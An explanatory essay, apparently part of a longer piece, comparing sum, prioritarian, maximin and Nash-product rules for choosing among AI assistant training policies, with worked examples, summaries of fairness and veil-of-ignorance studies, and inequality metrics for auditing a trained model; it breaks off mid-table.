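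Before committing to a floor, the company can at least calculate how much total wellbeing it would give up. Raising Group 3 from 3.2 to 4 lowers total wellbeing by 0.83 points for each point the group gains. Raising each member by another tenth of a point lowers it by 33.7 points for each point gained. Someone who cares a great deal about Group 3 could reasonably set the floor at 4 and no higher, which means releasing R.

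## Applying the rule to single answers, to users or to groups

A company that sets a wellbeing floor of 4 for Group 3 still has to decide whether the floor applies to the group's average, each member's own level, or the level that each kind of answer supports. A company using the priority rule or maximin faces the same decision, which can reverse the rule's ranking of the options.

Suppose two users each ask about two topics equally often. An alternating policy gives them wellbeing levels of 9 and 1 on the first topic and 1 and 9 on the second. An even policy gives both users 4.9 on both topics. Each number is the level a user would have if every answer were like those on that topic, and the user's actual level is the average across the two topics. The table shows each rule's scores, with the alternating policy first.

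| Rule | Applied within each topic | Applied to users' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 10 against 9.8: alternating | 10 against 9.8: alternating |
| Priority rule, γ = 1 | 2.20 against 3.18: even | 3.22 against 3.18: alternating |
| Maximin | 1 against 4.9: even | 5 against 4.9: alternating |

The sum rule gives the same result either way because the order of addition doesn't matter. The priority and maximin rules change their choice, and when applied within a topic, the priority rule chooses the even policy with γ as low as 0.1. If both users belong to one group, that group averages 5 on each topic under the alternating policy, so maximin over groups chooses the alternating policy even when applied within a topic.

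Averaging the reward scores for one user's answers makes sense if a good answer can make up for a bad one, as excellent tax advice might make up for a clumsy cover letter. It makes less sense if the bad answer gives a wrong drug dose, because the average leaves out the lasting harm that a true measure of the user's wellbeing would include.

The average also depends on what people ask. If more than about 51 per cent of the second user's questions are about the first topic, her average under the alternating policy falls below 4.9, and maximin over users favors the even policy instead.

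### Before or after the outcome is known

In the example, each user gets answers on both topics. Now suppose the alternating policy is a gamble instead. Users will end up at either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9 for good, with equal probability. The priority rule then has two forms, where E is the average over the possible cases:

Ex ante: g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[wₙ])

Ex post: E[g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)]

The ex ante form calculates each person's expected wellbeing before applying g. The ex post form applies g to the levels in each case and then averages the scores. With γ = 1, the gamble scores highest under the ex ante form, and 4.9 for everyone scores highest under the ex post form. The scores are the same as in the table.

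The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a gamble like this to show that each form has a drawback. The priority rule ranks the even outcome above the unequal one whichever case occurs, so preferring the gamble seems odd. But the gamble gives each person a higher expected level of wellbeing, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires choosing it. The ex post form violates that principle, while the ex ante form can choose an option that the priority rule ranks lower in every case. Any ranking that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton axiom faces this conflict, which the sum rule avoids by giving up that axiom.

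### One person with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) objected in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that the priority rule treats one person's possible futures like different people. In the encyclopedia's version of their case, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and doctors must treat her before anyone knows which.

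| Treatment | Level if severe | Level if slight | Expected level | Ex post score, g(w) = √w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The square root ranks options the same way as γ = 0.5. The ex post rule chooses the treatment for the severe impairment, although the other treatment gives Anandi higher expected wellbeing and the choice affects nobody else.

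In a second case, Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Treatment would raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The ex post rule favours treating Bernard, by the same arithmetic. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the two cases differ morally because Bernard and Chimwala have competing claims, whereas Anandi's case involves only one person. In their view, a rule that treats the cases alike ignores the separateness of persons.

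A developer faces a version of Anandi's case whenever a user's circumstances are unknown. Someone might ask how to spend a small windfall without saying whether they are in debt. Ex post priority gives extra weight to the possibility that the user is badly off, so it can favor one answer even if another would give that user higher expected wellbeing.

In reply, prioritarians can apply the ex post rule only when people's interests conflict, and follow expected wellbeing when a choice affects just one person. This gives the answer Otsuka and Voorhoeve want for Anandi, but a tiny effect on a second person could change which rule applies. Parfit proposed another reply, a hybrid of the ex ante and ex post forms.

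Others accept the verdict about Anandi. They imagine a child, Friedrich, who will get the same benefit in either of two futures, and argue that the benefit matters more in the future where he is badly off. That may be true, but it does not explain why concern for Anandi should override what is best for her in expectation. On competing claims, prioritarians can appeal to Adler's account, which gives Bernard the stronger claim because he is worse off.

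### Worse for everyone in expectation

*Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie, 2023) examines a case, found by the philosopher Toby Ord, that looks even worse for the ex post rule. One option is a gamble that puts two people both at 4 or both at 100, with equal probability. The other puts them at 36 and 49 for certain. The gamble gives each person an expected level of 52 and guarantees equality. With the square root, however, the ex post rule scores the gamble at 12 and the certain option at 13. It therefore chooses the certain option, which is less equal and gives both people a lower expected level.

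This happens because the concave function makes the rule averse to risk as well as to unequal levels. Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug replied that prioritarians place no intrinsic weight on inequality, so the case need not trouble them more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie objects that a utilitarian could use the same kind of reply to dismiss every example of an unfair distribution, since utilitarians place no weight on distribution either.

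His alternative is to calculate the equally distributed equivalent in each case and then average those levels. The gamble scores 52 and the certain option 42.25, so this rule chooses the gamble. It also follows Anandi's expected wellbeing, because with one person the equivalent is her own level. It still violates ex ante Pareto when people's fortunes differ. In the gamble between 9 and 1, for example, the equivalent is 3 at γ = 1, so the rule chooses 4.9 for everyone. The rule also violates separability under risk.

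A prioritarian can also deny that expected wellbeing measures how good a gamble is for someone. If a gamble's value to a person is instead the expected square root of their wellbeing, Ord's gamble is worth √4/2 + √100/2, or 6, to each person. The certain option is worth 6 to one person and 7 to the other, so it is worse for neither. Whether this defence works depends on how much risk it is reasonable to take with one's own wellbeing, which philosophers dispute.

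### Expected welfare in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers make the same choice when they train for several objectives or groups. An episode is one complete run of a task, and its return R lists the total reward for each objective. With a welfare function u, the two possible targets are

Welfare of expected returns: u(E[R])

Expected welfare: E[u(R)]

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, describe three actions that give two groups returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). They measure welfare by adding the logarithms of the two groups' returns. Picking the first and third actions half the time each maximizes the welfare of expected returns, since both groups then average 5. Always picking the middle action maximizes expected welfare, because log 4 + log 4 exceeds log 9 + log 1.

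They also trained a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. It served both groups in every episode when it maximised expected welfare, but when it maximised the welfare of expected returns, it served only one group per episode and balanced the groups across episodes. In a separate navigation task, maximising the welfare of expected returns produced higher average returns but a much wider spread. Kim and colleagues also define a family of targets between the two, which keeps part of the higher average while limiting the spread.

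Researchers disagree about which target is fair. *FairDICE* (2025) maximises the welfare of expected returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends that target, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. But nonlinearity only explains why the targets differ, not which one is fair. In the taxi example, a passenger who rides once has little reason to care that the taxi will serve their group in other episodes.

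Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) take the opposite view in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, arguing that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. They trained agents in a survival game to avoid violations such as killing harmless creatures. In one comparison, they allowed one violation per episode and matched the agents' average game scores. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.04 violations when training judged each episode separately, 1.14 when it limited the expected number, and 2.20 when it used fixed penalty weights. The methods were indistinguishable on average scores and violation rates. These results concern broken rules rather than users' wellbeing, but they show how an average can be acceptable even when some episodes are bad.

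One problem may require more than one target. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes three workers who share tasks involving a toxic substance. A large dose on one day can injure a worker, but so can smaller doses that build up over a month or several years, so the employer has to limit exposure over all three periods. An assistant's developer could similarly prohibit dangerous single answers while applying a distributive rule to each user's long-run average wellbeing.

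In ordinary preference training, an episode is one answer to one prompt. Expected welfare therefore applies the rule within each answer, while MaxMin-RLHF averages within each group before applying it. Applying the rule to a user's running total requires a record of how that user has fared so far, because past welfare can change which action is best. In Kim and colleagues' example, if the first group has already received 2, the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), and the best action for expected welfare changes from the second to the third.

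### What a group average hides

A good answer for one member of a group does not compensate another member for a bad one, so averaging over a group needs a stronger justification than averaging over one person's answers.

Suppose that under R, 15 people in Group 3 are at 5 and 15 are at 3, for an average of 4, while under Q everyone in the group is at 3.2. With γ = 1, R still scores 0.8 higher than Q when the priority rule is applied to group averages. When the rule is applied to individuals, Q scores higher, because the uneven levels within Group 3 lower R's score by almost 1.

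Maximin can also select a different option when it is applied to individuals instead of groups. If Group 3's average of 4.1 under S comes from 20 people at 5.15 and 10 at 2, while everyone in the group is at 4 under R, maximin over groups selects S. Maximin over individuals selects R, because S leaves 10 people at 2.

Smaller groups reduce this problem but need more data. Ten overlapping categories, such as age bands and languages, could produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, many with hardly any labels. Brodkey and colleagues keep one policy for each named group, rather than one for every combination, and give each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. Other things equal, a smallest group with 1 per cent of users requires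 ten times as many comparisons overall as one with 10 per cent.

They also measure how much disagreement a group average can hide. A group's residual is the difference between what its members would get from their own favourite answers and what they get from the best single policy for the group. The limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model can add to this difference. With enough data, and utilities between 0 and 1, the group's average under their method falls short of that best policy's by at most

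(D − 1) × residual

where D is the distortion limit from Gölz and colleagues' formula. At η = 10, D is 5, so a residual of 0.02 allows a shortfall of at most 0.08. The guarantee is therefore strong for groups whose members want similar things. It still covers only the average, and does not protect someone who disagrees with the rest of their group.

### Comparing each group with its own best policy

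Maximin compares groups with one another, whereas the October 2026 guarantees compare each group with the best it could get from a single policy. The table applies this second comparison to the company's four policies. Each entry is a group's highest available level divided by its level under the policy, so 1 means the group could not do better.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Worst ratio |
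|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Q | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| R | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| S | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

A company that minimised the worst ratio would choose R, while one that used maximin would choose S. Under R, the group with the worst ratio is Group 2, which is also the best off. The ratios measure how far each group is from its own best result, not which group is worse off. If all of Group 3's levels were ten times higher, none of the ratios would change, but a company using maximin would switch from S to P.

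This comparison can still reveal harm that a population average hides. In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee study, Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. Its average worst-group distortion was 1.28, compared with 1.12 for serving coffees at random.

### When personalised answers help

Giving groups different answers avoids much of the conflict between them. Brodkey and colleagues' simplest example has two possible answers and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any shared policy gives an average of 0.5, while a personalised one gives everyone 1.

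If the company could give each group answers from a different policy, it would use P for Group 1, Q for Group 2 and S for Group 3. The groups' wellbeing would be 7, 10 and 4.1, and the total would be 643, compared with 604 for the best shared policy. No group could do better under any of the four policies, so this assignment would be best under all three rules. For matters such as length, tone and reading level, personalisation may remove most of the need to choose between the rules.

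The rules conflict again when groups compete for training effort. Suppose everyone currently gets R and the company can personalise the model for only one group. Personalising it for Group 1 would add 36 points in total, compared with 20 for Group 2 and 3 for Group 3. The company would choose Group 1 under the sum rule or the priority rule with γ = 1, but Group 3 under maximin. The same problem arises for a language with little training data, because a language setting cannot make the model better at that language.

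Personalisation also doesn't help when an answer affects someone other than the user who asked for it. Suppose the assistant helps a landlord negotiate a higher rent, which raises the landlord's wellbeing from 8 to 9 and lowers the tenant's from 3 to 2.5. This help improves the outcome under the sum rule but worsens it under maximin and the priority rule with γ = 1. Equally good advice might help the tenant, but the two still can't both get the rent they want.

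Finally, the model needs information about what kind of user it is serving. Brodkey and colleagues assume that group membership is observable both in training and in use. They prove that if the observable information is unrelated to users' preferences, personalisation cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study a model that can ask users about their preferences. Users belong to one of two types with opposite typical preferences, though individuals sometimes depart from their type. The model guesses any preference it hasn't asked about, and each correct guess is worth 1 to the user. A preference the user has to state is worth 0, because the effort of answering cancels the benefit.

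Suppose users have ten yes-or-no preferences, 85 per cent of users belong to the majority type, and each preference has a 10 per cent chance of differing from what is typical of the user's type. If the model asks no questions, it treats everyone as a majority user. Majority users then get an expected benefit of 9 and minority users get 1, for an average of 7.8. If the model asks one question and uses the reply to infer the user's type, the expected benefit is 7.38 for every user.

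The sum rule therefore favours answering without a question. If the developer applies maximin and the priority rule with γ = 1 to these expected benefits, both favour asking. If the minority made up 30 per cent of users, the average without a question would fall to 6.6, and the sum rule would favour asking too.

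## Choosing between the rules

The sum rule selects Q for the company, maximin selects S, and the priority rule selects R over a wide range of γ. To decide between the rules, the company could ask people what they want an AI system to do, or look for a philosophical argument that favours one rule. It could also look for a policy that scores close to the best under all three.

### Which principle people choose for an AI assistant

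In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) put such a choice to 2,508 people in the UK. Each participant played in a group with three bots, which most participants believed were people. The players harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the players who started at the greatest disadvantage. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while others chose behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance and learned their position only afterwards.

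| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, behind the veil relative to a known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants steered a figure in a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

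An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72 per cent in favour of helping the disadvantaged. The effect did not appear in study 5, which suggests that how the principles are worded matters as well as the distribution itself.

After the round, participants imagined playing again from a new position and chose once more. For some of them, the principle they had picked would now cost them money. In study 2, among participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 per cent of those who chose behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. About 30 per cent of those who had chosen the largest harvest kept that choice, whether or not they had known their position.

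Weidinger and colleagues attribute the pattern more to fairness than to fear of a bad outcome. In study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitude to risk. But participants wrote these explanations after choosing, and "fair" is an obvious word to use when defending help for the disadvantaged, so the comparison probably overstates the role of fairness.

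The experiments also offered only two principles. Both the priority rule and maximin can recommend helping the disadvantaged, so the answers give some support to R or S over Q but don't help choose between R and S.

### The Nash product

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) reports an experiment comparing the sum of people's utilities with the Nash product, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The Nash product multiplies utilities instead of adding them, so doubling one person's utility offsets halving another's. It ranks options as the priority rule does at γ = 1, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Applied to the company's wellbeing levels, it selects R.

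Participants in the United States imagined advising a local health department on proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In each scenario, they picked the "best compromise" from three proposals, and some of them also saw charts. For example, one proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The sum is higher for the unequal proposal, 203 to 153, but the product is higher for the equal one, 132,651 to 10,201. The table covers the scenarios in which the sum and the product were highest for different proposals, with 216 responses in each row.

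| Charts | Chose the Nash product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Areas, which represent sums | 76% | 12% |
| Volumes, which represent products | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |

Support for the Nash product was highest with the chart that represented sums, so the charts did not simply push people towards the rule they depicted. Without charts, many people seem to have struggled with the numbers. Where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent picked it, not far above the third expected from guessing.

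In the medical visit example, the priority rule selects the equal proposal at any γ above about 0.47, and so does maximin. Someone who picks the equal proposal has therefore rejected the sum rule but has not shown a preference for γ = 1 in particular. Moore and colleagues compared the Nash product with maximin separately, and participants again strongly preferred the product. The word "compromise" may have made the product more appealing in both comparisons.

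The Nash product also has a bargaining interpretation, which can lead to a very different policy. Under this interpretation, the product multiplies people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose that without the assistant, Group 1 would be at 6.5, Group 2 at 7.5 and Group 3 at 1. R and S would leave Group 1 below 6.5, so its members would refuse both. Of the remaining two policies, P has the higher product of gains, because Group 1 gains 0.5 under P and only 0.3 under Q. The product of gains favours people who can manage well without the assistant. A company that wants the product to favour the worse off has to apply it to wellbeing levels instead.

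### Choosing a drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to choose one drink for two hotel guests, using a table of scores for how much each guest would enjoy each drink. In one of the 20 tables, the second drink scored 8 and 5, and the third scored 11 and 4. Maximin selects the second drink. The sum and the Nash product both select the third, with a total of 15 against 13 and a product of 44 against 40.

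Each version of the task had 33 to 36 participants. Gates and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices to see which of four rules described those choices best. For some participants, it was a rule that minimises inequality.

| Version | Maximin | Sum | Highest enjoyment for either guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant is the manager | 83% | 3% | 8% |
| A robot is the manager | 63% | 17% | 14% |
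| The participant is one of the guests, without knowing which | 48% | 18% | 27% |

The veil of ignorance seems to have reduced support for maximin here, whereas it increased support for the disadvantaged in the tree experiments. These results are compatible because the comparison groups differed. In the tree experiments, people who knew their own field had a selfish reason to favour it, which the veil removed. Here, the hotel manager had no stake in the outcome, so putting participants behind the veil introduced self-interest. Some participants then treated the choice as a gamble, and one wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy". The differences between the versions were not statistically significant overall, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a developer who wants impartial judgments should ask people to decide for others.

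Gates and colleagues also let some people serve the same guests two or three drinks. In the two-drink version, maximin described 87 per cent of participants when the researchers applied it to each guest's total enjoyment, but only about half when they applied it to each drink separately. People seemed willing to let a guest have a worse drink now and a better one later, which supports applying a distributive rule to a user's running total of wellbeing rather than to single answers.

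### How far these answers can justify a rule

All three studies found little support for the sum, but other experiments complicate that result. Moore and colleagues cite work in which participants preferred a strictly utilitarian distribution to maximin. Gates and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Frohlich and colleagues in which people behind a veil of ignorance preferred the highest average income subject to a floor. Neither Weidinger's nor Gates's participants had an option with a floor.

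None of these studies reproduces the company's choice between R and S, where a tiny gain for the worst off comes with large losses for everyone else. The studies used two guests or three equal groups, so participants never had to weigh a few people against many. Support for maximin in choices about drinks is therefore weak evidence of whether the same people would release S.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect survey would leave a moral question open. If 60 per cent of users favour a rule that benefits them, counting their answers raises the same problem as when the company counted their votes on policies. Surveys are better evidence of which rules users would accept and of how large a sacrifice they think a given gain justifies.

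### Three arguments from the veil of ignorance

Harsanyi and Rawls both used the veil of ignorance as an argument, not an experiment. If people who don't know their own position would rationally choose a principle, its appeal cannot come from anyone's selfish interest. They reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about what people behind the veil know and how they handle risk. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) sets out these assumptions and changes one of Harsanyi's to reach a rule between theirs.

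| | Chance of being each person | How people choose | Resulting rule | Company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Equal | Highest expected utility | Sum | Q |
| Rawls | Unknown | Best worst case | Maximin | S |
| Buchak | Equal | Extra weight on worse outcomes | Rank-based weights | R, with the weights below |

On Harsanyi's assumptions, someone about to become one of the company's users has a 60 per cent chance of joining Group 1, 10 per cent of joining Group 2 and 30 per cent of joining Group 3. Their expected level is 6.04 under Q and 5.84 under R, so they choose Q. Rawls thought they could not assign such probabilities and should therefore judge each option by its worst position, which is best under S.

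Buchak accepts the probabilities but denies that a rational person must simply average over them. In one of her examples, a cautious person starts with the level they are sure of, then adds each further gain multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. Under R, everyone gets at least 4, 70 per cent get a further 2.4, and 10 per cent get 1.6 more on top of that:

4 + 0.7² × 2.4 + 0.1² × 1.6 = 5.19

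Q scores 5.00, P 4.97 and S 4.55. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, this is ordinary expected utility. R is the best option for exponents between about 1.4 and 7.6.

People differ in how cautious they are, so Buchak needs a reason to pick one attitude to risk for everybody. She imagines an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would be safe but help only a little. You might use heat on yourself, but you should give your acquaintance ice, because you don't know whether he would take the risk. Buchak concludes that when we choose for strangers, we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A developer also chooses for strangers, but would have to judge how much caution is reasonable, because the argument doesn't specify a limit.

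In a later paper, *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends the same weights without the veil. She argues that a person's interests count for more because they are worse off than others, even though inequality is not bad in itself. In Parfit's version, priority depends instead on how well off the person is in absolute terms.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the assumption of equal chances. To use it, people choosing principles for a whole society would have to know how many people would end up in each social class under every principle, and he doubts that anyone could know this. His objection has less force for a company that has counted its users. Nebel's objection in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* is more troubling for a developer who is unsure what a policy will do. He argues that under uncertainty, Buchak's approach can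 recommend an option over one that every rational individual prefers, or over one that is certain to produce a better distribution.

The result also changes with the voting procedure. Michaeli (2012), in *On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'*, gives the people behind the veil many different attitudes to income. If they must all accept a distribution, the result is maximin. If a distribution fails only when they all reject it, the result is a ranking by geometric mean, the same ranking that the Nash product gives.

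*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies the veil to machine learning. It scores a model by the expected utility of a randomly chosen, risk-averse person, whose utility is their benefit raised to a power a between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the priority rule with γ = 1 − a, but the interpretation differs because a describes one person's attitude to risk, while γ describes how much different people's wellbeing matters. A developer who takes γ from a survey of attitudes to risk therefore needs an argument, such as Buchak's, that connects those attitudes to the weighting of different people's wellbeing.

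### Gabriel's argument and OpenAI's position

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, a co-author of the tree experiments, argued in 2020 for using the veil to choose principles for AI. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and evidence alone is unlikely to bring them to agreement. A developer who builds one moral theory into a powerful system therefore imposes it on people who reject it. Gabriel proposes asking instead what principles people would choose if they didn't know their social position or their own moral beliefs. He suggests that they would oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, though he is more tentative about this than about safety. This would lead them towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles. On a strong version of this view, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

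Harsanyi shows that this conclusion does not follow from the veil alone, because people behind it who maximise expected utility will accept a large gap if the average is high enough. Gabriel's more secure point is that a rule needs a justification acceptable to people with different moral views.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces the firm's public framework for how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI supports wide access to AI and opposes concentrating its benefits or control in a few hands. That principle would count against a model that served only Group 2. But the four policies each serve all 100 users, so the principle doesn't clearly favor one way of dividing the benefit among them.

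### Policies that are nearly best under every rule

A developer may not have to settle the argument. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio, that contains a nearly best option for every rule from the sum to maximin. They score a policy by

M_p = (average of wᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The power mean is the average at p = 1 and is defined as the geometric mean at p = 0. It approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Setting p = 1 − γ gives the priority rule's equally distributed equivalent.

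A portfolio has quality α if, for every p, at least one of its policies scores α times the best possible score or more. Developers choose α, for example 0.9, and then follow these steps:

1. Start at p₀ = −log N / log(1/α), where N is the number of people.
2. Train the best policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search for a higher p up to which this policy is certain to stay within the factor α.
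4. Move to that p and repeat until it reaches 1.

The starting point, p₀, covers maximin. For negative p, M_p is at most N^(−1/p) times the minimum, and this factor equals 1/α at p₀. The best policy at p₀ therefore gives the worst-off person at least α times the highest minimum that any policy achieves. The third step works because M_p never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at one value of p is at least α times the best score at a higher value, the policy is good enough at every value in between.

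The number of policies grows at most in proportion to log κ / log(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. It does not grow with the number of people. The guarantee requires positive rewards and assumes that training finds the best policy each time.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated allocation of disaster aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods and on data from an Indian maternal health programme that has to choose which women get a call from a health worker. The table shows the portfolio's lowest ratio to the best score across all values of p, then the same ratio for an equal number of policies trained at random values of p.

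| Policies in portfolio | Disaster aid | Health programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 / 0.647 | 0.924 / 0.716 |
| 2 | 0.904 / 0.890 | 0.982 / 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.937 / 0.892 | 0.982 / 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.998 / 0.888 | 0.982 / 0.947 |
| 5 | 1.000 / 0.889 | 0.994 / 0.957 |

In a simulated taxi service, a portfolio of three policies reached 0.97, but one of eight reached 0.87, below its target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in training, which would also affect a language model. The search also takes a lot of computation, since the five-policy health portfolio required solving the optimisation problem 30 times. A version that fixes the number of attempts in advance takes less computation and reached 0.982 with five.

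### A portfolio for the company

The company has only four policies, so it can calculate every score directly. Each entry below is a policy's score as a percentage of the best score any of the four achieves under that rule.

| Policy | Sum rule | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98 | 97 | 86 | 73 |
| Q | 100 | 99 | 90 | 78 |
| R | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| S | 80 | 84 | 89 | 100 |

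R achieves at least 96.7 per cent of the best score at every γ, so it is a portfolio by itself. With α = 0.9, Kim and colleagues' procedure would return both S and R, because it starts at the maximin end and does not search for the smallest set. Offering only the two extremes, Q and S, would be worse, since both score at least 10 per cent below R at γ = 3.

P is not the best policy at any γ from zero upwards, even though a pooled reward model scores it highest when labels are sharp. People who disagree about the three rules can therefore agree to reject P. They then need to settle only whether γ is below about 0.82, above about 10.7, or in between, where R is best.

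The percentages, like the priority rule's choice, depend on where the wellbeing scale has its zero. If the company added 10 to every level, S's lowest score would rise from 80 to 92 per cent. Decision-makers should therefore see each group's level under each policy alongside the percentages. Given how people responded in the experiments, the company should describe the options in words as well as charts. It could also hide the groups' names at first, so that nobody favours their own group.

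*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) shows why decision-makers need to see the effects on every group. When an earlier system acted on a request to prioritise people with low incomes, it also reduced the benefit to highly educated people, whom the request had not mentioned. In the paper's own system, a health worker asks to prioritise certain people, and a language model writes candidate reward functions. A separate component scores each candidate against each request, and the user chooses whether to select by the sum, the Nash product or the minimum of these scores.

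### Which rule suits which system

The sum rule is easiest to defend when the developer can help worse-off users in some other way, as might be the case for a coding assistant sold to businesses. If the company chose Q over R, it could use some of the extra revenue to give Group 3 free access or other help worth more than the 24 points that group loses. Everyone could then end up better off than under R, as long as the other groups kept part of their gain, but the argument fails if the company never provides the help.

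A general assistant is a better candidate for the priority rule. Its users live in very different circumstances, and its developer has to divide training effort between languages and between subjects such as tax planning and housing benefit. The size of each gain and the number of people who receive it both matter in these decisions, and maximin ignores them. If the developer can measure gains and rank users by wellbeing but has no reliable zero for its scale, Buchak's rank-based weights are an alternative.

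The case for maximin is strongest for systems that belong to a society's basic institutions, such as those that help courts decide on bail or agencies decide who gets support. People cannot switch to a competitor, and a bad result can affect the rest of their lives, so Rawls's reasons for focusing on the worst position apply more directly to these systems than to a chatbot. Even for these systems, a wellbeing floor would usually be easier to justify than a policy like S.

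A floor also suits topics on which one bad answer from an ordinary assistant can do lasting harm, such as drug doses or emergencies. The developer can set a minimum standard for those answers in every language the assistant supports, and use the priority rule for other answers. The developer can leave tone, length and reading level to personalisation.

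## Checking the trained model

The company compared P, Q, R and S using predicted wellbeing levels, so after training a reviewer has to find out what levels users actually reach. Reward scores cannot show this, because training raises them whether or not anyone's life improves. The reviewer needs new survey answers and outside data, on the same anchored scale as before, from users whose comparisons the company did not train on.

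### Figures to report together

The reviewer should report the average, the level of the worst-off group, the full distribution, and the total wellbeing given up to raise the worst off. The table gives these figures for the four policies and for a hypothetical fifth that leaves every user at 3. Losses and gains are relative to Q, which has the highest total. The last two columns are inequality indices.

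| Policy | Average | Groups 1, 2 and 3 | Total given up | Group 3's combined gain | Gini | Atkinson (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.90 | 7, 8, 3 | 14 | −6 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| Q | 6.04 | 6.8, 10, 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.138 |
| R | 5.84 | 6.4, 8, 4 | 20 | 24 | 0.111 | 0.055 |
| S | 4.83 | 5, 6, 4.1 | 121 | 27 | 0.058 | 0.013 |
| Everyone at 3 | 3.00 | 3, 3, 3 | 304 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Group 3's level is 4 under R and 4.1 under S, but S gives up six times as much total wellbeing as R. Group 3's levels alone don't show this difference.

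A real audit should show how wellbeing is distributed across individuals as well as groups, for instance by listing the level at each decile of a group's users. Wojtowicz and colleagues plotted each annotator's welfare under several ways of training. As they raised the assumed precision of people's choices, the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widened, both under pooled training and under the policy with the highest total welfare. A reviewer who has to assume a precision should therefore plot the distribution for several values.

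### The Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index

The Gini coefficient is the average difference in level between two randomly drawn users, divided by twice the average level. It is zero when everyone is at the same level and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Under P, the average difference is 1.86 and the average level is 5.9, so the coefficient is 1.86 / (2 × 5.9), or 0.158.

The Atkinson index is the proportion by which the equally distributed equivalent falls below the average. With γ = 2, a level of 5.52 for everyone would be as good as R. That is 5.5 per cent below R's average of 5.84, so the index is 0.055.

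The two indices rank P and Q differently. The Gini coefficient is lower for P because Q extends Group 2's lead over everyone else, but the Atkinson index with γ = 2 is lower for Q because it is more sensitive to the small rise in Group 3's level.

Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) applied such indices to preference models in *From Efficiency to Equity*, replacing income with the accuracy of the model's predictions for each user. Their largest dataset contains more than 500,000 choices between pairs of computer-generated images and identifies who made each choice. They tested CLIP, a general model of images and text, and PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on these choices. The table covers users who also appear in the training data.

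| Model and users | Average accuracy | Gini | Accuracy of top fifth ÷ bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all users | 46.9% | 0.18 | 28.1 |
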